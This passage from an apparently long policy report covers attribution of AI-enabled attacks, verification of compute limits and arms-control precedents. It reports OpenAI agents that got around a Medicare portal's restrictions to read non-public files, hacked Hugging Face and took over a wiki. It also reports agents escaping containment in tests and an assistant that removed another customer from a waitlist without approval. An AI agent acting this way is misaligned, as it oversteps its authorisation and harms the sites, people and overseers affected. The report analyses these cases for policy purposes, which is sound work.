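Beijing's reply has focused on the penalties. After Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of double standards and "AI hegemonism", according to Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University. The charge of double standards has some basis. Fortune (2026) compared Anthropic's complaint with a lawsuit the company agreed to settle for $1.5 billion in 2025, brought by authors who said it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries to train its models. But the charge is about whether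 Americans are entitled to object, and it does not answer the evidence about who used the accounts.

Even if Anthropic has identified every developer correctly, it has not shown that the Chinese government ordered the copying. Sanctions on the companies would require less proof than an accusation against the state.

The relaying creates another risk of error. In one ten-day period Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customers' requests to Claude, while those customers thought they were using Kimi. One customer was probably connected to the Chinese military and was analysing surveillance footage of a single person. If a customer asked Kimi for help with an attack, Anthropic might see the request coming from an account Moonshot controlled and blame Moonshot.

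### When nobody ordered the act

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked the agent to research spending on medicine during an internal test. When the site refused some of its requests, the agent got around the restrictions and read files that were not public. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

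We know who ran the agent that hacked an Australian government health portal because OpenAI admitted it. Without the admission, Australia might never have found out. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's systems had failed to detect the breach.

OpenAI took 84 days to admit the Medicare breach. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released in parliament, OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Officials did not read the message until the next day, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Both delays would have mattered if the agent had been disrupting a hospital.

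Companies do not always come forward first. In July another OpenAI agent spent days hacking the AI company Hugging Face. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* (iTnews) cites people familiar with the investigation, who said OpenAI noticed only after Hugging Face had contained the attack and the FBI had been alerted. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed a third incident, in which its agents took over a German wiki, only after Reuters had written about it.

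Deciding who is responsible is harder than identifying who was involved. Australian hacking offences generally require that a person intended to gain access and knew they had no permission, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have meant to enter the Medicare site. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that a government taskforce is considering whether anyone committed a crime and whether the law suits such cases.

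One approach is to examine what people did. OpenAI chose to run the agent without the usual safeguards of its public models, to connect it to the internet and to wait weeks before telling the victim. A court can judge whether those choices were careless without deciding whether software can have intentions. Carelessness depends partly on what the developer could have foreseen, and this has changed quickly. CNAS notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all disclosed in summer 2026 that agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests. A developer whose agent does the same today could hardly argue that the escape was unforeseeable.

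When members of the public use AI agents, several people may share responsibility for what the agents do. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a cyber intelligence agency, described an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had asked for a booking but had not approved either action. The user chose the task, the developer built the assistant, and the gym's software let it interfere with other people's bookings. Threatening to punish only the user would do little to prevent a repeat.

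### An accident that looks like an order

Nuclear powers may be unable to prove in time that an apparent attack was unintended. Melanie Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang addressed this problem in proposals published in September 2026, which grew out of a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. The Straits Times reported their fear that a government could have minutes to decide whether an AI system's interference with its nuclear command network was an attack. Sisson points out that the system might have malfunctioned, exceeded its instructions or fallen under somebody else's control. The victim could correctly trace the intrusion to an American or Chinese military computer and still be wrong about whether anyone had ordered it.

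Jiang shares Taddeo's worry that one country could mistake another's automated defence for an attack, and thinks merely suspicious activity could set this off. He would ban autonomous AI attacks on nuclear command systems and add protections for energy, finance and healthcare.

If both countries kept to such a rule, there would be fewer accidents, but each remaining incident would look more deliberate. Suppose that, without the rule, nine in ten intrusions into these systems would be accidents. Preventing 90% of those accidents would reduce every 10 intrusions to 1.9, and raise the share that somebody had ordered from 10% to about 53%. The rule would still be worth having, but it would make a quick explanation of any accident more valuable.

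The planned US–China incident channel could carry that explanation. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that China would use it quickly enough, because nobody in its system wants to talk to the United States until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days. A government could prepare by keeping tamper-resistant records of its agents' instructions, which would be more persuasive than a denial. But it would be reluctant to show a rival the records of a military system. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

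### An independent body for attribution

Davis and colleagues proposed a permanent international organisation to investigate major cyberattacks and publish its evidence. Its members would be technology companies, researchers and other non-governmental experts, with no formal representation for states. It would have no power to punish anyone. It would avoid the Security Council's veto, since no government could block a finding.

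Davis and colleagues excluded states from their proposed body because governments often make accusations for political reasons and then withhold the proof. Private investigators have weaknesses too. They want publicity, and some have ties to governments. Critics have accused the Russian company Kaspersky of ignoring Russian attacks, and the CIA's investment fund helped to finance FireEye. Davis and colleagues hoped that the body's members would check one another's work. A permanent body could also keep a shared database and agree on names for hacking groups. Different companies called one Russian group APT28, Sofacy, Strontium and Fancy Bear, which made it harder for outsiders to see that the companies were discussing much the same hackers.

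The organisation that Davis and colleagues propose would lack the best evidence on who gave the orders, because states with good intelligence rarely share it. Publishing an intercepted message reveals to the target which of its communications are insecure. A government may also keep quiet because naming a culprit creates pressure to respond. The United States never formally accused China of taking millions of personnel records in 2015, though many people believed it was responsible. Davis and colleagues accept that their organisation could not solve some cases without secret intelligence.

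Eichensehr, in *Decentralized cyberattack attribution*, is sceptical of making one institution responsible for attributing cyberattacks, since it would take significant time to set up. Companies and researchers already make accusations when governments will not, and they are often faster and more detailed. Several independent investigations can catch a mistake that a single body might miss. A response on the Internet Governance Project's website supported a non-governmental body but argued that it would need legal immunity, presumably because the people it named might sue.

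Companies hold much of the useful evidence in AI cases, so a non-governmental body could do more than in ordinary hacking cases. It could compare records from several hosts and find that users banned by one had moved to another. But the companies would often be parties to the dispute. Anthropic made the accusations in the copying cases, and OpenAI was responsible for the agent in the Medicare case. Neither should help judge its own case, and a panel drawn mostly from American companies would not convince China. The body would need Chinese experts, and investigators who could inspect customers' data without publishing it. If the attacker had used an open-weight model, there would be no customer data to inspect.

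### Where threats need help from duties

Threats of punishment are most credible against state hackers who use a hosted model and large companies that copy one, because investigators can often identify the group or company and both have something to lose. The quick return of the scientists' reseller suggests that account bans alone will not deter them. A government would have to add penalties, and it would probably need its own intelligence to accuse another state.

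Threats do much less to prevent misuse of open-weight models, attacks ordered by hidden clients of firms for hire, and accidents. In these cases, governments would do better to impose duties before anything goes wrong. They could require companies that host models to verify high-risk customers, keep records for a set period and share warnings. The publisher of an open-weight model would have to test it before release, since it could not close users' accounts afterwards. Governments could also require developers to contain and monitor their agents and report a breach within days. They could enforce these duties with penalties on companies within their reach.

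A duty also changes what an investigator has to prove. In the Medicare case, if a rule had required notice within three days of discovery, OpenAI's delay would have broken it, whatever the agent or its makers intended. States could accept a similar duty to investigate and stop an attack from their territory once another state reports it. The victim would then have to show only that it gave notice and that the attack continued, not that a government ordered it.

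## Can compliance be verified without giving away secrets?

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) says that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and that no scientist had calculated either. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and wording, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

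Suppose a country has 50 suspicious tremors a year, one of them a secret test, and inspectors choose which to visit at random. They would have a 6% chance of finding the test with three inspections and a 14% chance with seven. Good intelligence would help them choose better, but how much risk is acceptable can't be calculated.

Better instruments have since reduced this doubt but not removed it. The network that monitors nuclear tests can now identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT. In June 2020 it recorded two much smaller events, 12 seconds apart, more than 100 km from China's former test site. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* quotes the network's head as saying in February 2026 that these data alone cannot establish the cause with confidence.

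### Why states refuse to be watched

Rivals could often save money by limiting their weapons together, yet they rarely do. A state could dispel fears of secret cheating by letting inspectors in, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspectors also learn things that would help in a war. For example, an inspector checking a base for banned missiles may find out how to attack it.

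In their model, one state is tempted to arm secretly and the other monitors it. If we leave out the discounting of future payoffs, the first state keeps the agreement when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the monitor detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the benefit the state would lose if the agreement ended, G is its gain from succeeding and k is the cost of trying. If λ = 0.1, S = 20, G = 100 and k = 1, the right side is 9, so the monitor must detect at least 39% of attempts. If G were 200, the monitor would have to detect 94%.

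Openness also has an upper limit. The more a state reveals, the better its rival would do in a war or an arms race, and at some point the rival would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement. If that point comes at the level of openness that gives 60% detection, an agreement is possible in the first example, at any detection rate between 39% and 60%, but impossible in the second. An AI agreement would resemble the second example if governments expected a lead in AI to be decisive.

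Coe and Vaynman also find that if monitoring revealed nothing except whether a state was complying, an agreement would be possible no matter how strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the other state would notice a breach immediately and could respond as it would have without an agreement. For AI, this assumes the other state has kept its ability to respond. A government that had closed its own laboratories might take longer to catch up than if it had never signed.

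The historical cases mostly fit the theory. Between the world wars, the great powers' most successful agreement limited only large warships, which spies could monitor. Britain resisted the inspections that broader limits would have required because it feared exposing its military weaknesses. Most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each superpower could watch from outside. Other scholars put more emphasis on domestic opponents. Coe and Vaynman reply that these opponents are hard to satisfy only because the necessary inspections are dangerous.

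Daley places AI data centres between missile silos and biological laboratories. Silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Like silos, data centres are large, and they need a lot of power, but the same building may serve ordinary customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces.

### An agreement to declare large training runs

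Daley imagines an agreement between the United States and China. Each must declare any training run above a set amount of compute before it starts, and let the other side monitor it. The agreement provides warning but lets developers continue to build more capable models. AI companies and data centre operators keep tamper-evident records, which a jointly governed technical office compares with chip inventories. If the figures don't match, the office can ask for access.

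Daley thinks this is plausible only if neither country expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. A leader that expected a monopoly would have little reason to warn its rival, so the agreement is easiest to reach when the race is least dangerous.

The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for models with "systemic risk" at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and President Biden's order on AI safety, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶. The table shows how governments might check compliance with such a threshold. Its last column draws largely on *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms.

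| Check | What it catches | What it misses | What it reveals | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite search | Large undeclared data centres | Small or disguised sites | Location and approximate size | In use |
| Chip accounting | Chips that disappear after manufacture | Chips sold before tracking began | A country's total compute and where it is | Registries need engineering work |
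| Power measurement | Unexpected activity on known chips | Hidden work that looks like declared work | The timing and intensity of work | Basic metering in use; detailed checks experimental |
| Usage logs and re-running | False descriptions of declared work | Work left out of the logs | Code, data and models, unless both sides trust the place of testing | Billing records in use; trusted testing sites still to be built |
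| Attesting chips | Work that breaks the rules on equipped chips | Older chips and chips with stolen keys | Very little, if the design works | Years of research needed |
| Inspections | Missing chips and tampered meters | Unknown sites and activity between visits | Layout, bottlenecks and possibly military work | Available now |
| Whistle-blowers | Secret sites and deliberate deception | Small, loyal teams | Whatever the person knows | Available, but effectiveness unknown |

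Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least developed. Many mechanisms already in use rely on cooperation from the company or country being checked.

### Finding sites and counting chips

Outsiders can already learn a good deal about large sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which the research group updated on 6 November 2026, estimates the size of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia. Epoch concluded that three buildings were operating by August because satellite images showed cooling towers, signs of moving fans and parked cars. It estimated that the buildings' computers used 170 megawatts (MW) and had the computing power of 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of compute.

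The estimate also relies on company statements, assumptions about which chips Huawei installed and a report that about 76% of the racks were occupied. It shows roughly what the site could do, but satellite images cannot show whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions.

Smaller sites are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, explain that a site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. They cite a test in which a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 MW from satellite images but missed all four below that size. Because there were only four, the exact limit is uncertain.

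In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer to track the chips. Only a few factories can make the most advanced ones, and inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared site. But many chips were sold before any such system existed. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch could identify the owners of 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips, and they estimate that about a million would remain unaccounted for after further work. Inspectors would also need access to the factories that supply Huawei, since monitoring Nvidia's suppliers would not reveal chips made in China.

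### What meters and logs can prove

A power meter outside a data centre's computers is hard for the operator to falsify, but power is a poor measure of how much computation took place. The energy per operation depends on the chip's voltage and on the format and values of the numbers it processes, all of which the operator controls. A dishonest operator can do the declared work efficiently and use the saved energy for other computation.

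*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured how much hidden work this leaves room for on Nvidia's A100 chips. In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity, which is possible because hidden work may use a faster number format. A schedule designed to evade the meter hid at least 41%. With the strictest extra checks, including re-running the declared work under the same conditions, the most that could be hidden fell to 5.9%. If that figure held at a site like Horinger, hidden work could still reach 10²⁶ operations in about four months.

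Meters are better at recognising what kind of work a chip is doing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power cable of one Nvidia chip and recorded the current during its normal, declared work. A program then raised an alarm whenever the current looked different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among customer requests, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

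The method depends on a recording of normal work that contains no hidden training. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28-minute recording used to set the alarm, the program completely missed one form of hidden training. It still caught ordinary training, so a routine test would not have exposed the fault. The experiment used a small model on a single chip, and Kimpson did not test whether an operator could fool the program by adjusting the disguise. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models power readings from a whole site's meter, in which training produces a regular pulse that is absent during inference, the use of a finished model.

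A developer can log a training run by saving copies of the model along the way and recording which data it used between them. Inspectors then choose some of the steps between copies at random and repeat them to see whether they get the same result. If 2% of the steps are false, repeating 100 gives an 87% chance of finding at least one. The check cannot find a training run that was never logged, so inspectors must also account for how the chips were used the rest of the time.

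Chips round numbers slightly differently, so a cheat can blame rounding when an inspector repeats a computation and gets a different result. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) removes that excuse for inference by reproducing every rounding decision on an ordinary processor. Inspectors would still need a place to repeat the work without being able to copy the model, and Scher and Thiergart call a data centre that both countries trust "a tall order". *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that both sides could trust to record the data entering and leaving a group of chips. The design is schematic and does not address undeclared sites.

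### Attesting chips, inspectors and insiders

In principle, a chip could measure how much computation it had done or which program it was running, and sign the result with a secret key stored on the chip. Inspectors could check the signature without seeing the model or its data. A chip could also support a claim about its location by answering signals from several servers at known locations. Because a reply cannot travel faster than light, the delay limits how far the chip can be from each server.

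Anyone who extracted the key could forge these reports. Each country would also have to trust chips that the other had designed, which might contain hidden flaws. Ansari cites estimates that secure metering on chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that enough of these chips would come into use after another four years. If developers started now, enough would be in use by roughly 2032 to 2034.

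Human inspectors could start much sooner. They could count chips, install cameras and check that nobody had bypassed the meters. Their visits would also risk exposing the most secrets, because they might see how a company connects its chips or which projects serve the military. They could most safely check that a site has been switched off, since there would be no work to observe. Koopmanschap and Barten treat shutdown as the last resort when other checks leave too much doubt.

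Whistle-blowers can expose a site that inspectors do not know about. If 500 people know of a violation and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is 99%. With 20 people, it is 18%. Both figures are probably too high, because colleagues share loyalties and fears and so do not decide independently. AI agents do a growing share of research, which may reduce the number of people who need to know about a violation.

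*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines six layers of verification: security features on chips, network monitors, physical sensors, whistle-blowers, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer would provide evidence independently, so the others could still work if one failed. But a cheater will choose the violation that is easiest to hide. If inspectors would detect 95% of violations at known sites but only 30% at secret ones, the cheater will build a secret site and face a 30% risk of detection.

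Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify activities that use thousands of chips for several months. They expect that it will remain possible to evade the chip-based and sensor-based layers of verification until researchers make substantial progress.

### How the threshold loses its value

Even a perfectly enforced threshold becomes less useful as developers learn to do more with less compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed to reach a given performance level halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, performance that takes 10²⁶ operations to reach today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years.

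The table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach different thresholds if its chips used 8-bit arithmetic and ran at 40% of their maximum speed.

| Hidden site | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 5 months | 15 days | 1.5 days |
| 1,000 H100s | 4 years | 5 months | 15 days |
| 100 H100s | 40 years | 4 years | 5 months |

With a threshold of 10²⁶, inspectors mostly need to worry about sites large enough for satellites to find. If the threshold is lowered to 10²⁵ to keep up with better algorithms, a site that looks like a supermarket from above could break the rule in five months. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden sites to fail before other parts of verification do.

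The data from Ho and colleagues end in 2023, and the rate at which the compute requirement falls may have changed since. If the requirement now halved every four months, it would fall tenfold in just over a year.

Developers also improve models after pretraining, the stage when a model first learns to predict text. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which use more computation to work through a problem. Ansari lists other ways around a training threshold, such as fine-tuning an existing model or distilling a larger one. A treaty could count this computation too, but inspectors would then have to examine much more ordinary commercial activity.

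An intelligence recursion could begin in this gap, because copies of a finished model could do the research without a large training run. Daley's agreement would require a declaration only when they began training a successor above the threshold.

Developers can also spread a training run across several sites. Twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each would have more compute in total than Horinger, and each would be too small for satellites to detect reliably. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the connections between small groups of chips, so that the chips could still serve customers but could not efficiently train a large model together. Ansari warns that new training methods need less communication, and reports that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are far smaller than the most capable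 ones, so the restrictions may still be useful for some years.

### What inspectors could hardly check

Large training runs are the easiest part of AI development to verify, because they need thousands of chips and last long enough for inspectors to notice them. Algorithms are much harder to verify, because researchers can test ideas on small computers and keep the results in their heads. One country could therefore gain a large lead while reporting its use of compute truthfully.

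Military use is also difficult to verify. Baker and colleagues point out that a small AI system may be enough for a narrow military purpose, and a developer can adapt a civilian model without another large training run. Counting chips also wouldn't show whether either country was keeping to the understanding Bessent described in November, that humans should be involved in military decisions. To check that, inspectors would need access to weapons and command systems, where the danger of exposing secrets is greatest.

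Intentions are even harder to verify. Two governments could declare identical training runs, one to improve medical research and the other to prepare for a bid for dominance. The declarations would give a rival time to ask questions and prepare a response, but the rival could not tell from them which government was telling the truth.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley argues that improving one part of verification can worsen another. A government that fears spying will restrict what inspectors can see, which leaves its rival less certain of its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country then use that uncertainty to demand more access, which increases the first government's fear of spying.

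AI can intensify this cycle. Records of chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are, especially when an AI system combines them with satellite images and job advertisements. A government must also consider what future systems could learn from data it hands over today. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues more generally that better monitoring technology does not always make arms control easier, because the same information can bring a military advantage.

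In the first example from Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement was possible between 39% and 60% detection. Suppose better analysis lets a rival extract more secrets from the same records, so that openness becomes dangerous at 35% instead of 60%. No level of detection would then allow an agreement, even though the monitoring technology has improved. A method that detected more cheating without exposing anything else would widen the range. Daley's cycle is therefore a risk but not a certainty, and much depends on whether engineers can separate evidence of compliance from other information.

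That separation is Daley's first recommendation. Inspected countries should be able to check what a monitoring system collected, kept and disclosed. He admits that nobody has shown this to work across a whole agreement against a hostile state, and that some information will always leak.

He also wants independent teams to test ways of cheating before negotiators argue about them. In the test-ban debate, opponents pointed out that exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity could muffle its seismic signal. This was possible, but how much it mattered in practice depended on uncertain assumptions about the rock and how well a cheat could conceal the work. Opponents chose the assumptions most favourable to cheating, while supporters stressed the difficulties. Joint tests would make it harder for either side to exaggerate.

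Scientists from several countries spent two decades developing and testing methods that negotiators later included in the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI is changing too quickly for that timetable, so Daley proposes short rounds of testing that could begin unofficially, before any treaty talks. Detection must also be fast, because a site like Horinger, running at 40% of its maximum speed, could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 18 days. A monthly report might arrive after the developer had finished the model and copied it elsewhere.

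## What inspection and enforcement achieved in arms control

Detecting a hidden training run within days would do little good if no government then acted. The treaties on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons differ in how members check compliance and in what happens to violators. The weapons differ too, so any comparison of the treaties is rough.

| Case | Norm | Means of checking | Who can punish | Record |
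|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Complete ban, in force since 1975 | No inspections | Security Council, after a complaint | The Soviet Union ran a large secret programme |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Complete ban, in force since 1997 | Inspectors and, since 2018, a team that names culprits | Members can suspend a violator's rights; anything more is for the Security Council or individual states | Members destroyed all the stocks they declared, but Syria went on using gas |
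| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | All but five members renounce nuclear weapons, since 1970 | Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Security Council | Only North Korea has joined, announced its withdrawal and built a bomb |
| Non-use of nuclear weapons | No general ban that the nuclear powers accept | Nobody could miss a nuclear attack | The victim and its allies | No use in war since 1945 |

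### A ban without inspectors

The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, partly because it thought they had limited use on the battlefield. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the treaty and then expanded its own programme. An organisation called Biopreparat, which officially made vaccines and other medical products, developed weapons from diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

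Outsiders got one strong clue to the Soviet biological weapons programme in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but the Biological Weapons Convention gave them no right to inspect the plant. A member that suspects a breach can turn to the Security Council (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022, *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*), but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

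Krasner treated secrecy as a sign that a norm still holds. Soviet leaders carefully hid their biological weapons programme, but the need for secrecy did not make it any smaller. Negotiators later spent six years on a system of inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, until the United States rejected their draft in July 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets without catching a determined cheat. An AI agreement could meet the same objection.

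### Inspectors who could name a culprit

The Chemical Weapons Convention set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors visit military sites and chemical plants. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stocks, more than 72,000 tonnes. Gas has some military value because it forces soldiers to fight in masks and protective suits. Scharre and Lamberth think most states gave it up because this advantage did not outweigh the suffering gas causes and the fear that an enemy would respond in kind.

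Syria's government had little of that sort to fear from the rebels it was fighting. In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. The United States threatened air strikes, and within weeks Syria had joined the convention and promised to give up its chemical weapons, of which it declared about 1,300 tonnes. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that a threat of force would similarly push a government into accepting AI inspectors. Under the US threat, Syria gave up most of a dangerous arsenal, but chemical attacks continued, some with sarin and others with chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical.

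After Russia's veto closed the UN-backed panel that had blamed Syria, the members of the OPCW, where no state has a veto, voted in 2018 to create their own team to identify attackers. In four reports between 2020 and 2024, the team blamed the Syrian air force for five attacks in 2017 and 2018, including one in Douma that killed 43 people. It blamed Islamic State, which is not directly bound by treaties between governments, for a mustard gas attack in 2015.

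The OPCW's own penalty was slight. In April 2021 its members suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office. The United States and other countries imposed sanctions and carried out limited military strikes, but President Bashar al-Assad stayed in power until rebels overthrew him in 2024, as the Council on Foreign Relations points out. The strikes may have had some effect, since the latest attack that the team has attributed to Assad's forces, at Douma, came a week before the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian chemical weapons sites. But Assad was winning the war by then and had less need of gas.

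A majority vote was therefore enough to get round the veto on investigation. It could not produce a punishment that Assad would have minded.

### When inspection and enforcement separate

If the IAEA's board finds that a state has broken its obligations under the NPT, it reports the state to the Security Council.

Before 1991 inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared sites but missed a secret effort to enrich uranium, because they rarely looked anywhere else. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider access. It also decided that the heavy sanctions it had imposed when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 would stay in force until Iraq disarmed. By the late 1990s inspectors had dismantled what remained of the nuclear programme. They returned in November 2002 and had found no evidence of a revival when the United States and its allies invaded in March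 2003. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991. Iraq had obstructed inspectors for years, so the suspicion that it had revived the programme had some basis. But other governments could reasonably conclude that a favourable inspection report would not protect them, which gives them less reason to comply.

Inspectors were right about North Korea, but the Security Council did too little in response. In 1992, samples showed that the country had probably made more plutonium than it admitted. The IAEA reported North Korea to the Council in 1993, and the Council only urged the country to cooperate. A 1994 deal with the United States froze plutonium production until the deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors and announced that it was leaving the treaty. The Council imposed broad sanctions only after the first nuclear test, in October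 2006, 13 years after the IAEA's report.

Iran's case shows that enforcement can work but can also fail. When the IAEA reported Iran to the UN Security Council in 2006, the Council ordered it to halt some nuclear activities and then imposed sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia and China voted for those measures. The sanctions gave Iran a reason to accept a 2015 deal limiting its uranium enrichment.

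That deal also included a way around the veto. If a party complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing that resolution, but none could use its veto to block them. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later exceeded its limits. In August 2025 France, Germany and Britain triggered the mechanism, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, according to the United Nations' *No Agreement on Way Forward, UN Political Chief Tells Security Council*. Russia and China disputed that the procedure was valid. A similar clause could protect an AI agreement from a veto, but it could not make an unwilling major power apply the sanctions.

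On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations because it had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined in. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% before the attacks. That is enough for 10 nuclear weapons if enriched further, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

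The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three enrichment plants, but inspectors lost track of the uranium. Iran suspended cooperation and has since kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. A second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought further strikes. Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites* reports that the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October that remote monitoring had shown no sign of repair or rebuilding. But he said his agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted the uranium.

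The IAEA board three times put off reporting its 2025 finding to the UN Security Council, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council*. It reported the finding on 9 September 2026, after a vote of 23 to three, with Russia and China opposed. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the move "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), because Russia and China can block any new penalty. In the almost 15 months between the finding and the report to the Council, a data centre like Horinger could complete about 25 training runs of 10²⁶ operations.

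In November, Iran was making the inspectors' return conditional on a wider political agreement. Its deputy foreign minister said the request to see the damaged sites was probably meant to assess how well American weapons had worked, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي*, an Arabic report on Grossi's briefing that month. Whatever his motives, an inspector checking for missing uranium would also see what the bombs had done, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

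The attacks are relevant to MAIM because Hendrycks and Khoja use Iran as their comparison. The United States and Israel carried out a threat of preventive attack and did severe damage. But according to a 2026 paper from Perry World House, their efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to negotiate away its programme have not so far succeeded. An attack on a data centre could leave more doubt about whether it had worked, because a developer can copy a model's parameters to another site far more easily than Iran can move uranium, and the attacker might not know whether a copy had survived.

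### Why nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945

The nuclear powers have never accepted a general ban on using their weapons, and no authority exists to punish them for doing so. Yet they have fought many wars without using one. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes this largely to the nuclear taboo, the belief that using nuclear weapons is simply wrong. The United States accepted a stalemate in Korea and defeat in Vietnam, although neither North Korea nor North Vietnam had nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) argues that the NPT strengthened the taboo by making it part of a global institution.

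Others think leaders mainly feared retaliation, as Scharre and Lamberth argue about wartime restraint in general. Nazi Germany killed vast numbers of people with gas, but did not use it against powers that could reply in kind. Early in the Second World War, Hitler held back from bombing British cities because he expected Britain to bomb German ones in return. The same fear can explain why the United States and the Soviet Union never used nuclear weapons against each other. It explains less well why the United States did not use them in Vietnam, though American leaders also had to consider how Moscow and Beijing might respond.

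The public's attachment to the taboo may be weak. In a survey published by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino in 2017, about 60% of Americans approved of a hypothetical nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers. Leaders may be more cautious than survey respondents. Both explanations are probably partly true.

Restraint in using nuclear weapons has depended on the memory of Hiroshima and on the fact that everyone would recognise a nuclear attack. Some uses of AI could be just as recognisable, such as an attack that shuts down a country's hospitals, but training a more capable model is not. If superintelligence gave its owner a decisive advantage, the loser might also be unable to retaliate.

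### The conditions for success and frontier AI

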